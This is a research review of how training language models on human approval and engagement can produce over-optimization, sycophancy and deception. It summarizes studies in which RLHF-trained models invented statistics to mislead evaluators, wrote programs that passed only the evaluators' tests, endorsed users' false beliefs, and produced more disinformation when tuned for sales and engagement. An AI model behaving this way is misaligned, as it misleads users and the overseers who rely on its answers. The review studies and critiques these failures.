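The analogy is weakest for the judge and the proxy. A buyer eats the puffs she pays for, but a rater often judges answers meant for someone else. Sales come from real customers, while a model in training mostly gets its scores from a reward model, which makes its own mistakes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how reward models respond to features like structure, length, jargon and vagueness, and found that their scores conflicted with the majority human preference in 39.4% of evaluations.

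The food and scarcity evidence is about a different gap, between what people pick and what is good for them, so a fair test needs human judges. The comparison yields five predictions about models that experiments could contradict, but it proves nothing about models by itself.

### Quality rises, then falls, as the search widens

Searching for recipes people like has done them some good, as with Prego's chunky sauce, but people gained weight on the ultra-processed meals in Hall's inpatient trial. These are different products, so they don't show how the benefit changes as a single product is optimized further, and nobody has measured that for food. Gao and colleagues measured it for language models, but with a large reward model in place of people. The prediction for real raters is that their approval will keep rising after the benefit to users has begun to fall.

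Unlike a food company's search, preference training usually has a divergence budget, which limits how far the model can move from its starting point. A tight enough budget would stop the search while answers were still improving. But if developers choose the budget that gives the highest rater approval, and raters have blind spots, the budget will be too loose.

To test the prediction, researchers could draw sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 answers to a practical question, such as how to get a deposit back from a landlord. People would choose the best answer in each set through a knockout, comparing two at a time. The researchers would then count how many tenants got their money back by following each winning answer. If tenants still did better with the best of 1,000 than with the best of 100, the prediction would be wrong over that range. If the benefit levelled off without falling, people's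 errors would look more like the noisy taster's than like those of the taster with the blind spot.

### The winners combine ordinary features at unusual strength

A cheese puff contains the same fat, starch and salt as a buttered potato, but in higher concentrations. Preference training should likewise produce answers that overuse features that are useful in moderation. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in language research, summarizes earlier findings consistent with this prediction. Answers get longer during preference training, and raters and reward models favour lists, bold text, links, emojis and agreement with the user's views.

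Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Each person wrote a prompt and saw answers from up to four of 21 models. Among answers to the same prompt, length had the strongest link with ratings. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in length went with a rating 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings.

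The median answer was only 57 words long, and more words probably did help at that length, so raters' preference for longer answers doesn't show a blind spot. A rule-based search of people's comments found that 24% had asked at least once for something longer or more detailed, while 7% had asked for something shorter. The preference would become a problem if training made answers ten times as long and raters still scored longer ones higher.

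The features in the study also explain little of what people liked. When two answers came from the same model, weights estimated from people's first ratings identified the preferred answer only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a search can turn a small preference into a large effect. If thousands of ratings slightly favor longer answers and show no consistent preference on anything else, training will reliably make answers longer.

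The evidence from food supports this prediction less well than it seems to, because researchers dispute why people overeat. Interim results from Hall's second trial suggest that energy density matters more than combinations of fat, sugar and salt. If so, a search may strengthen a feature that the judge hardly notices. Even when people like a feature, more of it isn't always better, as the bliss point shows. Shops sell ice cream, which is roughly 20% sugar and 10% fat, rather than an equal mixture of honey and animal fat, which is about 40% sugar and 50% fat.

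Researchers could test this prediction by estimating which features raters reward in ordinary answers, then searching widely for the highest-scoring answers. Evidence against the prediction would be top answers that had ordinary length, formatting and agreeableness and scored highest because they were more accurate, or top answers that depended on something ordinary answers never contain, such as a strange phrase that happened to score well.

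### Raters needn't feel that anything is wrong

The people in Hall's first trial overate without rating the food much differently. The Austrian students who compared a selected list of cities did worse than the others but were slightly more confident. If raters are like them, they will be just as satisfied and confident when they choose a worse answer found by a wide search.

Chen and colleagues' data show how this could happen. Before rating anything, people scored how much seven qualities mattered to them, and they gave being "factual and informative" an average of 89 out of 100. The survey didn't mention length. People perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but that perception was almost unrelated to the density of numbers and names in an answer. They may have been right, because a longer answer of the same density contains more facts. The analysis covers only people's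 perceptions, so it can't show whether length misled them.

People who said they cared more about a quality didn't clearly give more weight to the text feature that Chen and colleagues had designed to measure it. But they did give higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. So the first result may reflect poor measures more than a lack of self-knowledge.

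The biggest difference between food and answers is that people can revise their judgment of an answer by rereading it, looking up a claim or noticing padding, while reasoning doesn't change how sugar tastes. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, so at least some of them rewarded what they said they wanted. Developers can also help raters, for example with an expert's notes or time to check sources. Still, someone comparing a hundred answers may rely on first impressions, which are closer to appetite than to reflective judgment.

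Researchers could search many candidate answers for ones that are appealing but poor, pair each with a better but less appealing answer, and ask people to choose between them and say how sure they are. If people's confidence fell along with their accuracy, the prediction would be wrong, and developers could treat low confidence as a warning. If people chose badly in thirty seconds but well in ten minutes, haste would explain the errors, and food would be a poor guide to careful rating.

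### Harm appears in delayed measures before it appears in ratings

At the flash-sale retailer, a low-stock message raised sales immediately but led to more product returns later. *Dark Patterns*, an article on manipulative web design, describes a similar delay. If a search engine shrinks the "Sponsored" label on its ads, clicks rise immediately, but people may take much longer to notice and lose trust.

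In the two-selves model from Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform that tracks only session length can see steady improvement until a user quits. If the user who wants ten items per visit values each of those items at two units, and the time spent on each item, wanted or not, subtracts one, her net benefit per visit falls from 9 units to 1 as her average session grows from 11 items to 19. Once the average passes 20, visiting is no longer worth it, and she quits.

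Food and scarcity cues predict that people will keep rating a model's answers highly on first reading, even after the results of following those answers have started to get worse. This won't apply to tasks whose results can be checked quickly, such as programming, where tests can show within minutes whether the code works. Advice about a career or a marriage has no such test, and the developer may have replaced the model several times before the results are known.

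A study could collect immediate ratings, then follow the same users for months and record exam marks, money saved or a second rating. The prediction would look weaker if the immediate ratings fell before the later results did, or if they predicted those results equally well after wide and narrow searches.

### Nobody has to intend it

*Dark Patterns* warns that a design process focused too heavily on A/B tests can produce manipulative pages "even if that is not the intent". Kleinberg and colleagues modelled a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare, and it can still do harm. Likewise, well-meaning developers with conscientious raters will sometimes train a model to give answers that please people without helping them.

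But well-meaning developers can also change their target. Google once altered its advertisement labels so that people had trouble telling advertisements from ordinary search results, and reversed the change after a backlash. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and patched them. That is a good reason to expect developers to correct many faults, but a weaker reason to expect them to correct faults that raters like. Somebody has to notice a problem before anyone can patch it, and these faults may be harder to notice than Google's new labels, which critics could see.

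This prediction is nearly impossible to refute as stated, because no number of deliberate cases would rule out an accidental one. A stricter version concerns raters who are told to reward only what helps the user and who try to do so. If models trained on their ratings kept giving more helpful answers as the search widened, and harm appeared only when developers rewarded engagement or persuasion, then intentions would matter more than the food comparison implies.

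### The dispute over ice cream

Writers on AI risk have long used treats to illustrate two different claims. The first is that someone can exploit a judge. In *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a candy bar as matching human taste buds better than anything hunter-gatherers ate. The signal that once went with healthy food, he wrote, "has been hijacked". He blamed competition, because companies gain from making food tastier and have no equally strong reason to make it healthy.

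In Yudkowsky's later argument about ice cream, the person who eats it is now the trained system. Evolution did the training by favouring people who survived and reproduced, and a liking for ice cream is one of the odd results. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, summarizes the version in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that version, humans' liking for ice cream or sucralose would have been very hard to predict, and for the same reason nobody can predict what today's AI models will lead to once their successors are far more powerful.

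Either claim could be true without the other. Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model and any goals it has unchanged, but it can still return a flattering answer because the reward model overrates flattery. Even if raters never made a mistake, they might train a model that behaved well in every case they saw while pursuing a different goal that happened to coincide with good behaviour in those cases. Better raters would fix the first problem but might not help with the second.

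Critics have mostly disputed the inference from evolution to AI, which *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls "barely justified". Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, answered the ice cream example in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argues that evolution couldn't shape people's desires directly and instead built a reward system in the brain. Ice cream activates that system, so people who eat it enjoy it and learn to want more. He concludes that developers should not reward AIs for bad actions.

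Barnett and colleagues make a similar point about how natural selection and training work. Natural selection acts only on genes, which don't contain anything a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network. They think training is more like upbringing. A child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too.

Others have disputed whether ice cream was so hard to predict. In the book's example, aliens who knew what human bodies need might have guessed that people would love bear fat with honey and salt flakes. *And it was surprisingly good* describes serving this dish at a writers' gathering, where six people filled in a survey. On average, they gave both the bear fat and ice cream 8.5 out of 10. However, people who volunteer to eat bear fat aren't typical, and they scored the ice cream from memory. A sceptical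 reply noted that supermarkets don't sell the dish, and others answered that bears are very hard to farm. The aliens might therefore have predicted people's tastes roughly correctly without predicting what shops would sell.

The critics are right that evolution is a poor model of how developers train AI, since developers can watch what a model does and change what they reward. But their replies don't solve the problem of models exploiting a judge's mistakes. "Don't reward bad actions" works only if the judge can recognize them, and Pope himself says this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know. If Barnett and colleagues are right that developers get what they train for, developers will also get whatever raters reward by mistake. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes this as an AI whose motivations fit the reward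 too well, errors included. Barnett and colleagues themselves count sycophancy and reward gaming among the most plausible future risks.

When a model misbehaves, its training record can help tell the two problems apart. If raters or the reward model scored the same behaviour highly during training, then someone exploited the judge deliberately or the search did so by accident. If the behaviour first appears in situations unlike any the judge saw, and nothing similar was rewarded before, the better explanation is the one Yudkowsky worries about, which is the goals the model acquired in training.

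## Does training on approval teach models to mislead or flatter?

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization without human judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first direct test of whether training on approval produces answers that fool people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training. The researchers trained small language models to win approval, then paid people to check the models' work.

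### Wrong answers that more people accepted

In one reading task, a model received a question about a passage and two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. An evaluator who had the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged nearly 4,000 words, which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and they earned twice as much for a correct decision as for a wrong one.

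In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a puzzle. Ten students, most of them studying computing or electronics, had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and they could run it on their own inputs.

For the reading test, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built from human verdicts on similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people ask a question and vote for the better of two models' answers. They had too few human verdicts on programs to build a reward model for those. Evaluators in a pilot study had usually tried only two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available.

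Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it changed what the evaluators thought:

| | Reading, reward from similar verdicts | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

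In the first column, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading test both before and after the model was trained. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Before training, wrong answers were often easy to spot, for example because they argued for one option and then the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. One answer about free academic journals included made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The wrong programs became more complicated and harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's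 program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

The reading test results fit the prediction from the food comparison that raters wouldn't notice anything wrong. Evaluators marked more wrong arguments as correct with 100% confidence after the model was trained than before. When they judged programs, they made most of their extra mistakes with only 75% confidence.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers, or on the full set of programming tests. These models were right more often than the models trained on approval, and their wrong answers fooled people much less. So most of the trouble came from flaws in the reward, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. But people's approval of the control models rose only slightly or even fell, partly because training for the reading test hadn't rewarded the model for explaining its answers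 well. A developer who compared the models by approval would therefore have picked the ones that were right less often and misled people more.

### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the experiment's code. They think these bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit, and may explain much of the result. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim.

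The original paper has some possible weaknesses. Its summary of the training data lists the question and the two answers as the model's input, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the model had little chance of learning to answer better, and could earn more reward mainly by arguing more persuasively. The list may not be complete, because some of the model's arguments quoted real lines from the passage. The programming reward was also unusual, because it was given for passing the two easiest tests for each puzzle, out of an average of 34. A developer with that many tests would have no reason to do this.

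Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. Carroll also worked on *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), which argues that training on users' feedback encourages a model to manipulate whichever users are vulnerable to it. Chandna and colleagues dispute whether Wen and colleagues showed this happening under ordinary conditions. The experiment is good evidence that answers optimized for a flawed reward can fool attentive people who are short of time, but weak evidence that developers' usual methods have this effect.

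### How training amplifies a behaviour

A model can win approval through misleading arguments or through *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when preference training will make sycophancy more common.

Suppose a user's question reveals a false belief. Before training, 30% of a model's replies endorse the belief and 70% correct it. The reward model gives every endorsement 1 point and every correction 0. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by

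e^(strength × reward)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The strength is how hard training pushes towards reward, and it equals 1/β, where β is the divergence penalty.

At strength 1, endorsements have a weight of 0.3 × 2.72, or 0.82, and corrections keep their weight of 0.70, so endorsements make up 0.82/1.52, or 54%, of replies. At strength 2, endorsements have a weight of 0.3 × 7.39, or 2.22, and make up 76% of replies. Training made an existing kind of reply more common without adding a new kind.

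The general rule covers any behaviour and any pattern of rewards:

increase in the behaviour's share = covariance of the behaviour with e^(strength × reward) / average of e^(strength × reward)

We calculate both the covariance and the average over the starting model's replies. In the example at strength 1, dividing the covariance by the average gives 0.36/1.52, or an increase of 24 percentage points. Training amplifies a behaviour when it is over-represented among high-reward replies. Best-of-N follows a similar rule. When the reward model is used to pick the best of four replies, the result is an endorsement unless all four are corrections. That happens 24% of the time, so the result is an endorsement 76% of the time, the same as with training at strength 2.

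Because the formula uses an exponential, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction now scores 1 point, while nine in ten endorsements score 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 3. Corrections score higher on average, and training at strength 0.5 reduces the share of endorsements from 30% to 26%. But the share is 31% at strength 1 and 71% at strength 2. A developer who tested only strength 0.5 would conclude that training had made the model more truthful.

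Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly disappears if the starting model is already confident of the facts and almost never endorses the false belief. This is true at moderate strengths but not at high ones. If 1% of replies endorse the belief and the rewards are the same as in the first example, the share rises to 3% at strength 1 and to 60% at strength 5.

### How often do reward models favour the mistake?

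Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor replies that endorse a user's mistake over replies that correct it. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions by having the user either suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

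The reward models favoured the mistake on 30–40% of the questions, which is a lot, but they favoured the truth on the rest. When the researchers used best-of-N search, the winning replies became more sycophantic as N grew on the questions where the reward models favoured the mistake, and less sycophantic on the others. Across all the questions, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

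According to the theorem, the gap comes from the raters. Only comparisons between an endorsement and a correction can teach a reward model to favour one over the other. How strongly raters prefer the endorsement also matters. If raters choose the endorsement 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose endorsements more often overall, yet the average reward is higher for corrections.

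Raters may prefer an endorsement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If sharing the mistake is an important reason, people who rate answers to their own questions should produce more sycophantic models than people who rate answers to someone else's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this, and it would be easy to test.

### Where the preference for agreement comes from

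The usual explanation for sycophancy is that raters like agreement. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested this directly in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to judge how far each answer in three collections of human preferences agreed with the user. They first checked the grader against people, and it matched the majority verdict on 275 of 299 examples.

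| Source of the preferences | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers picking the more helpful answer) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users voting on a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. Many users were also right, so agreeing with them was appropriate. The researchers conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

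The breakdown by type of claim is less reassuring about Chatbot Arena. When users made wrong moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost, compared with 14.2 points for correct factual claims. In Community Alignment, the margin for wrong moral claims was −2.3 points, so raters slightly preferred to see the user corrected. This shows that human raters don't always prefer flattery. But the two groups differ in who the raters are, what they were shown and what they were asked to judge, so it is hard to say which of these made the difference.

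Training can also amplify a weak preference into a large effect. Excluding ties, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.36 under the Bradley–Terry model. If endorsing a false belief earned 0.36 more reward than correcting it, training would raise the share of endorsements from 30% to 38% at strength 1 and to 72% at strength 5.

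Some developers replace human raters with an AI judge that follows written criteria, but those criteria can also reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write criteria for pleasant-sounding values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on each of 20 values, once with criteria promoting the value and once with criteria promoting its opposite.

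The researchers measured inappropriate agreement, in which a model goes along with a claim it should challenge. With a neutral judge, the average rate was 37.9%. Models trained to promote the values averaged 39.9%, and models trained on the opposite values averaged 36.9%. This gap is small, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew from 0.3 points after ten training steps to 3 points after 1,000. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it. So the experiment shows that kind-sounding criteria can cause the problem, but not that they usually do.

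The largest effect in the study required no training. Many assistants store a profile of the user and add it to each request. When the researchers put a matching one-paragraph profile just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. Preference training may have created the tendency that the profiles bring out, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

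### Training models to sound warm

Approval can also favour warmth, which can make a model more likely to agree with users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 real chatbot answers in a warmer tone without changing their meaning, then trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers. In the paper's illustration, a user who has been feeling down says the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

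The warm models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points overall, 11 when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is mostly above these averages. Most of the models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

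The researchers also trained three of the models on the same answers in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. The most likely explanation is that warm people often avoid contradicting one another in the writing that models learn from, so a model that imitates warmth also picks up this habit.

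This training used imitation of examples, not preferences, so it isn't direct evidence about training on approval. But raters may well like warmth, and if so, training on approval could make a model less accurate even if no rater ever preferred a false answer to a true one. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every method of making models warmer reduces accuracy, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

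### What flattering answers do to people

None of this would matter much if users disliked or ignored flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often.

Part of the comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them 51% of the time. The Decoder, a news site about AI, describes one person who left a bag of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention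 to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate. The 51% figure probably exaggerates the models' bias, though. The researchers used only posts where the community had faulted the poster, so even random disagreement with the human verdict counted as flattery.

The three experiments that followed are more informative. In two of them, a total of 1,605 people imagined being in such a dispute and read a reply that endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to endorse or criticize their actions. On a seven-point scale, people who got the flattering replies felt more in the right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and 1.0 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. When people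 wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had been flattered apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

Yet people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to return to the model that gave them. Many described that model as "objective" or "fair". This is the closest anyone has come to showing that the same answers can win approval and leave people worse off. It also suggests how ratings could mislead a developer, as may have happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy in April 2025.

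A warm, human-sounding tone didn't significantly change people's sense of being right or their willingness to make amends. Telling them that the reply came from an AI didn't either, although they trusted it less and rated it lower. So the reply's content mattered more than its tone, and telling someone warmly that they were wrong needn't do the same harm.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the real conflicts, some participants may have been right, in which case the flattering model gave them good advice. The study also measured only what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they made up with the other person or were glad they had.

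### What counts as sycophancy, and how do models score?

Most research on sycophancy doesn't involve users. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none of the studies it covered had asked people how they perceived the model's behaviour. Some studies gave a model a made-up user, such as a 38-year-old PhD candidate, and checked whether its answers shifted to suit that user, but such a shift could also be reasonable personalization. Batzner and colleagues recommend calling these results "agreeableness bias" unless researchers have measured human perceptions.

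The criticism is fair for the studies they reviewed, which date from 2022 to 2024. It applies less to Cheng and colleagues, who measured how flattering answers affected people. Those effects arguably matter more than whether people recognize flattery. If people rarely recognize it, asking them about it would understate the problem.

A more basic difficulty is that agreeing with someone isn't always a fault. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that an answer is sycophantic only if the user has signalled a belief or wish, the answer moves towards it, and the answer becomes less truthful, balanced or independent as a result. Suppose a student says that she is upset about failing an exam and that the marking was unfair. A model that says it is sorry to hear this is being polite, but it is being sycophantic if it agrees about the marking without having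 seen the exam. Li and colleagues have tried their rule on only 48 examples so far.

In an October 2026 study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues try to make this distinction by counting agreement as a failure only when the user's claim needed challenging. Without any profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases, with some Claude models close to zero. The newest models tested were from the GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 generation, and developers have since released newer ones. The researchers also designed the questions to elicit agreement, so these rates don't measure how often models agree inappropriately in everyday use.

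The same models also agreed inappropriately more often when the user seemed closed to disagreement (34% of the time on average) than when the user seemed open to it (14%). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise found that sycophancy depends on how certain the user claims to be. Models may therefore be least likely to correct the users who most need it.

The wide spread between models is encouraging. Preference training is common across the industry, so if it inevitably produced flattery, no model should have scored close to zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't examine how the developers trained these models, so we can't tell from their results which methods made the difference.

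## What happens when models are tuned for sales and engagement?

A paid rater gets an instruction such as "pick the more helpful answer" and earns the same whichever answer she picks. A company can also train a model on customer behavior such as purchases, votes, clicks, thumbs-ups and return visits the next day. Customers have one advantage over raters, since they judge answers to their own questions, sometimes by spending their own money. But nobody has asked them to reward helpfulness, and the company earns more when they buy, click or return more. Its rivals are also looking for ways to increase these behaviors, so a company that stops looking early may lose customers. Geoffrey Bible gave much the same reason for not cutting the sugar and salt in Lunchables.

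### Competing for simulated customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training models for sales and engagement makes them less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles, all under instructions to stay truthful.

GPT-4o mini, another language model, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies. For each product, the model in training wrote two pitches, and each simulated customer commented on both and chose one. In the simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model to imitate the pitch most customers chose. In the other, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They trained on 1,024 products and tested on another 1,024, and did the same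 with candidates and articles. They then used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content.

El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. These are relative increases, and some start from a very low base:

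| Share of messages with false claims | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The sales result is the weakest. A "6.3% increase" means simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's 56.3% of the time. That gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from Llama with text feedback, and it amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. When GPT-4o graded the untrained model's pitches three times, the share it marked as misleading ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, which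 is a larger difference than training produced. The election figures also combine two models, since the vote figure is from Llama and the disinformation figure is from Qwen.

The social media figures do belong together, and they are much more reliable. Qwen's false posts rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024, and repeated gradings gave nearly the same results. But Llama's posts also became more engaging, while its disinformation fell by 29%. Training for engagement doesn't always make a model less truthful, even in an experiment designed to look for this effect.

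El and Zou repeated their experiments with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading pitches and populism still rose, by an average of 18.0% and 19.3% respectively. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

Simulated customers were a fair guide to what attracts real ones. When people compared Llama's pitches from before and after training with text feedback, they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. But the simulation ends when the customer chooses, so it leaves out what happens if a claim proves false. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims. A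 buyer might return the case or leave a bad review, and a reader can look up a suspicious news story.

The experiment also involved less competition than its title suggests. Training compared two pitches from the same model and kept the better one, and no rival adapted to them. The experiment therefore shows what training for an audience can do, but not whether rivals would push one another further.

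### Competing for votes on a leaderboard

Developers compete for real people's votes on Chatbot Arena, where a high rank brings publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million comparisons from the site. It found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March.

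Picking the highest-scoring model is best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of answers, so part of the winner's score may be luck. To measure how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

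Arena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, replied that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error. It calculated that picking the best of 50 tests adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning 51.6% of comparisons against an equal model instead of 50%. It said this advantage disappears as new people vote, and that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. It also planned to mark some heavily tested models' scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

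Arena is right that fresh votes will correct a score that is high by luck. But they won't correct a score that is high because voters overrate something, since the next 2,000 voters will probably overrate it too. Meta's entry gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, which voters may have been rewarding. According to The Decoder (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to suit human preferences.

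Singh and colleagues also trained three copies of a small model on different amounts of Arena data. The copy trained without any won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B on a set of Arena questions, while the copy whose training mix was 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objects that GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the comparisons. The exam result also isn't evidence of harm, because better conversation needn't improve a model's knowledge of law or chemistry. It does suggest that a large gain in apparent popularity need not mean a model knows more.

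Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the dispute. But the main disagreement is about whether optimizing for people's preferences is good, rather than about the data. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's operators said that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". That is true only as far as people's votes reflect what is good for them.

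### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a clear case of a company trusting its users' approval too much. In an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

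The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers made many versions of the update. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one version, HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to flatter users and keep them talking.

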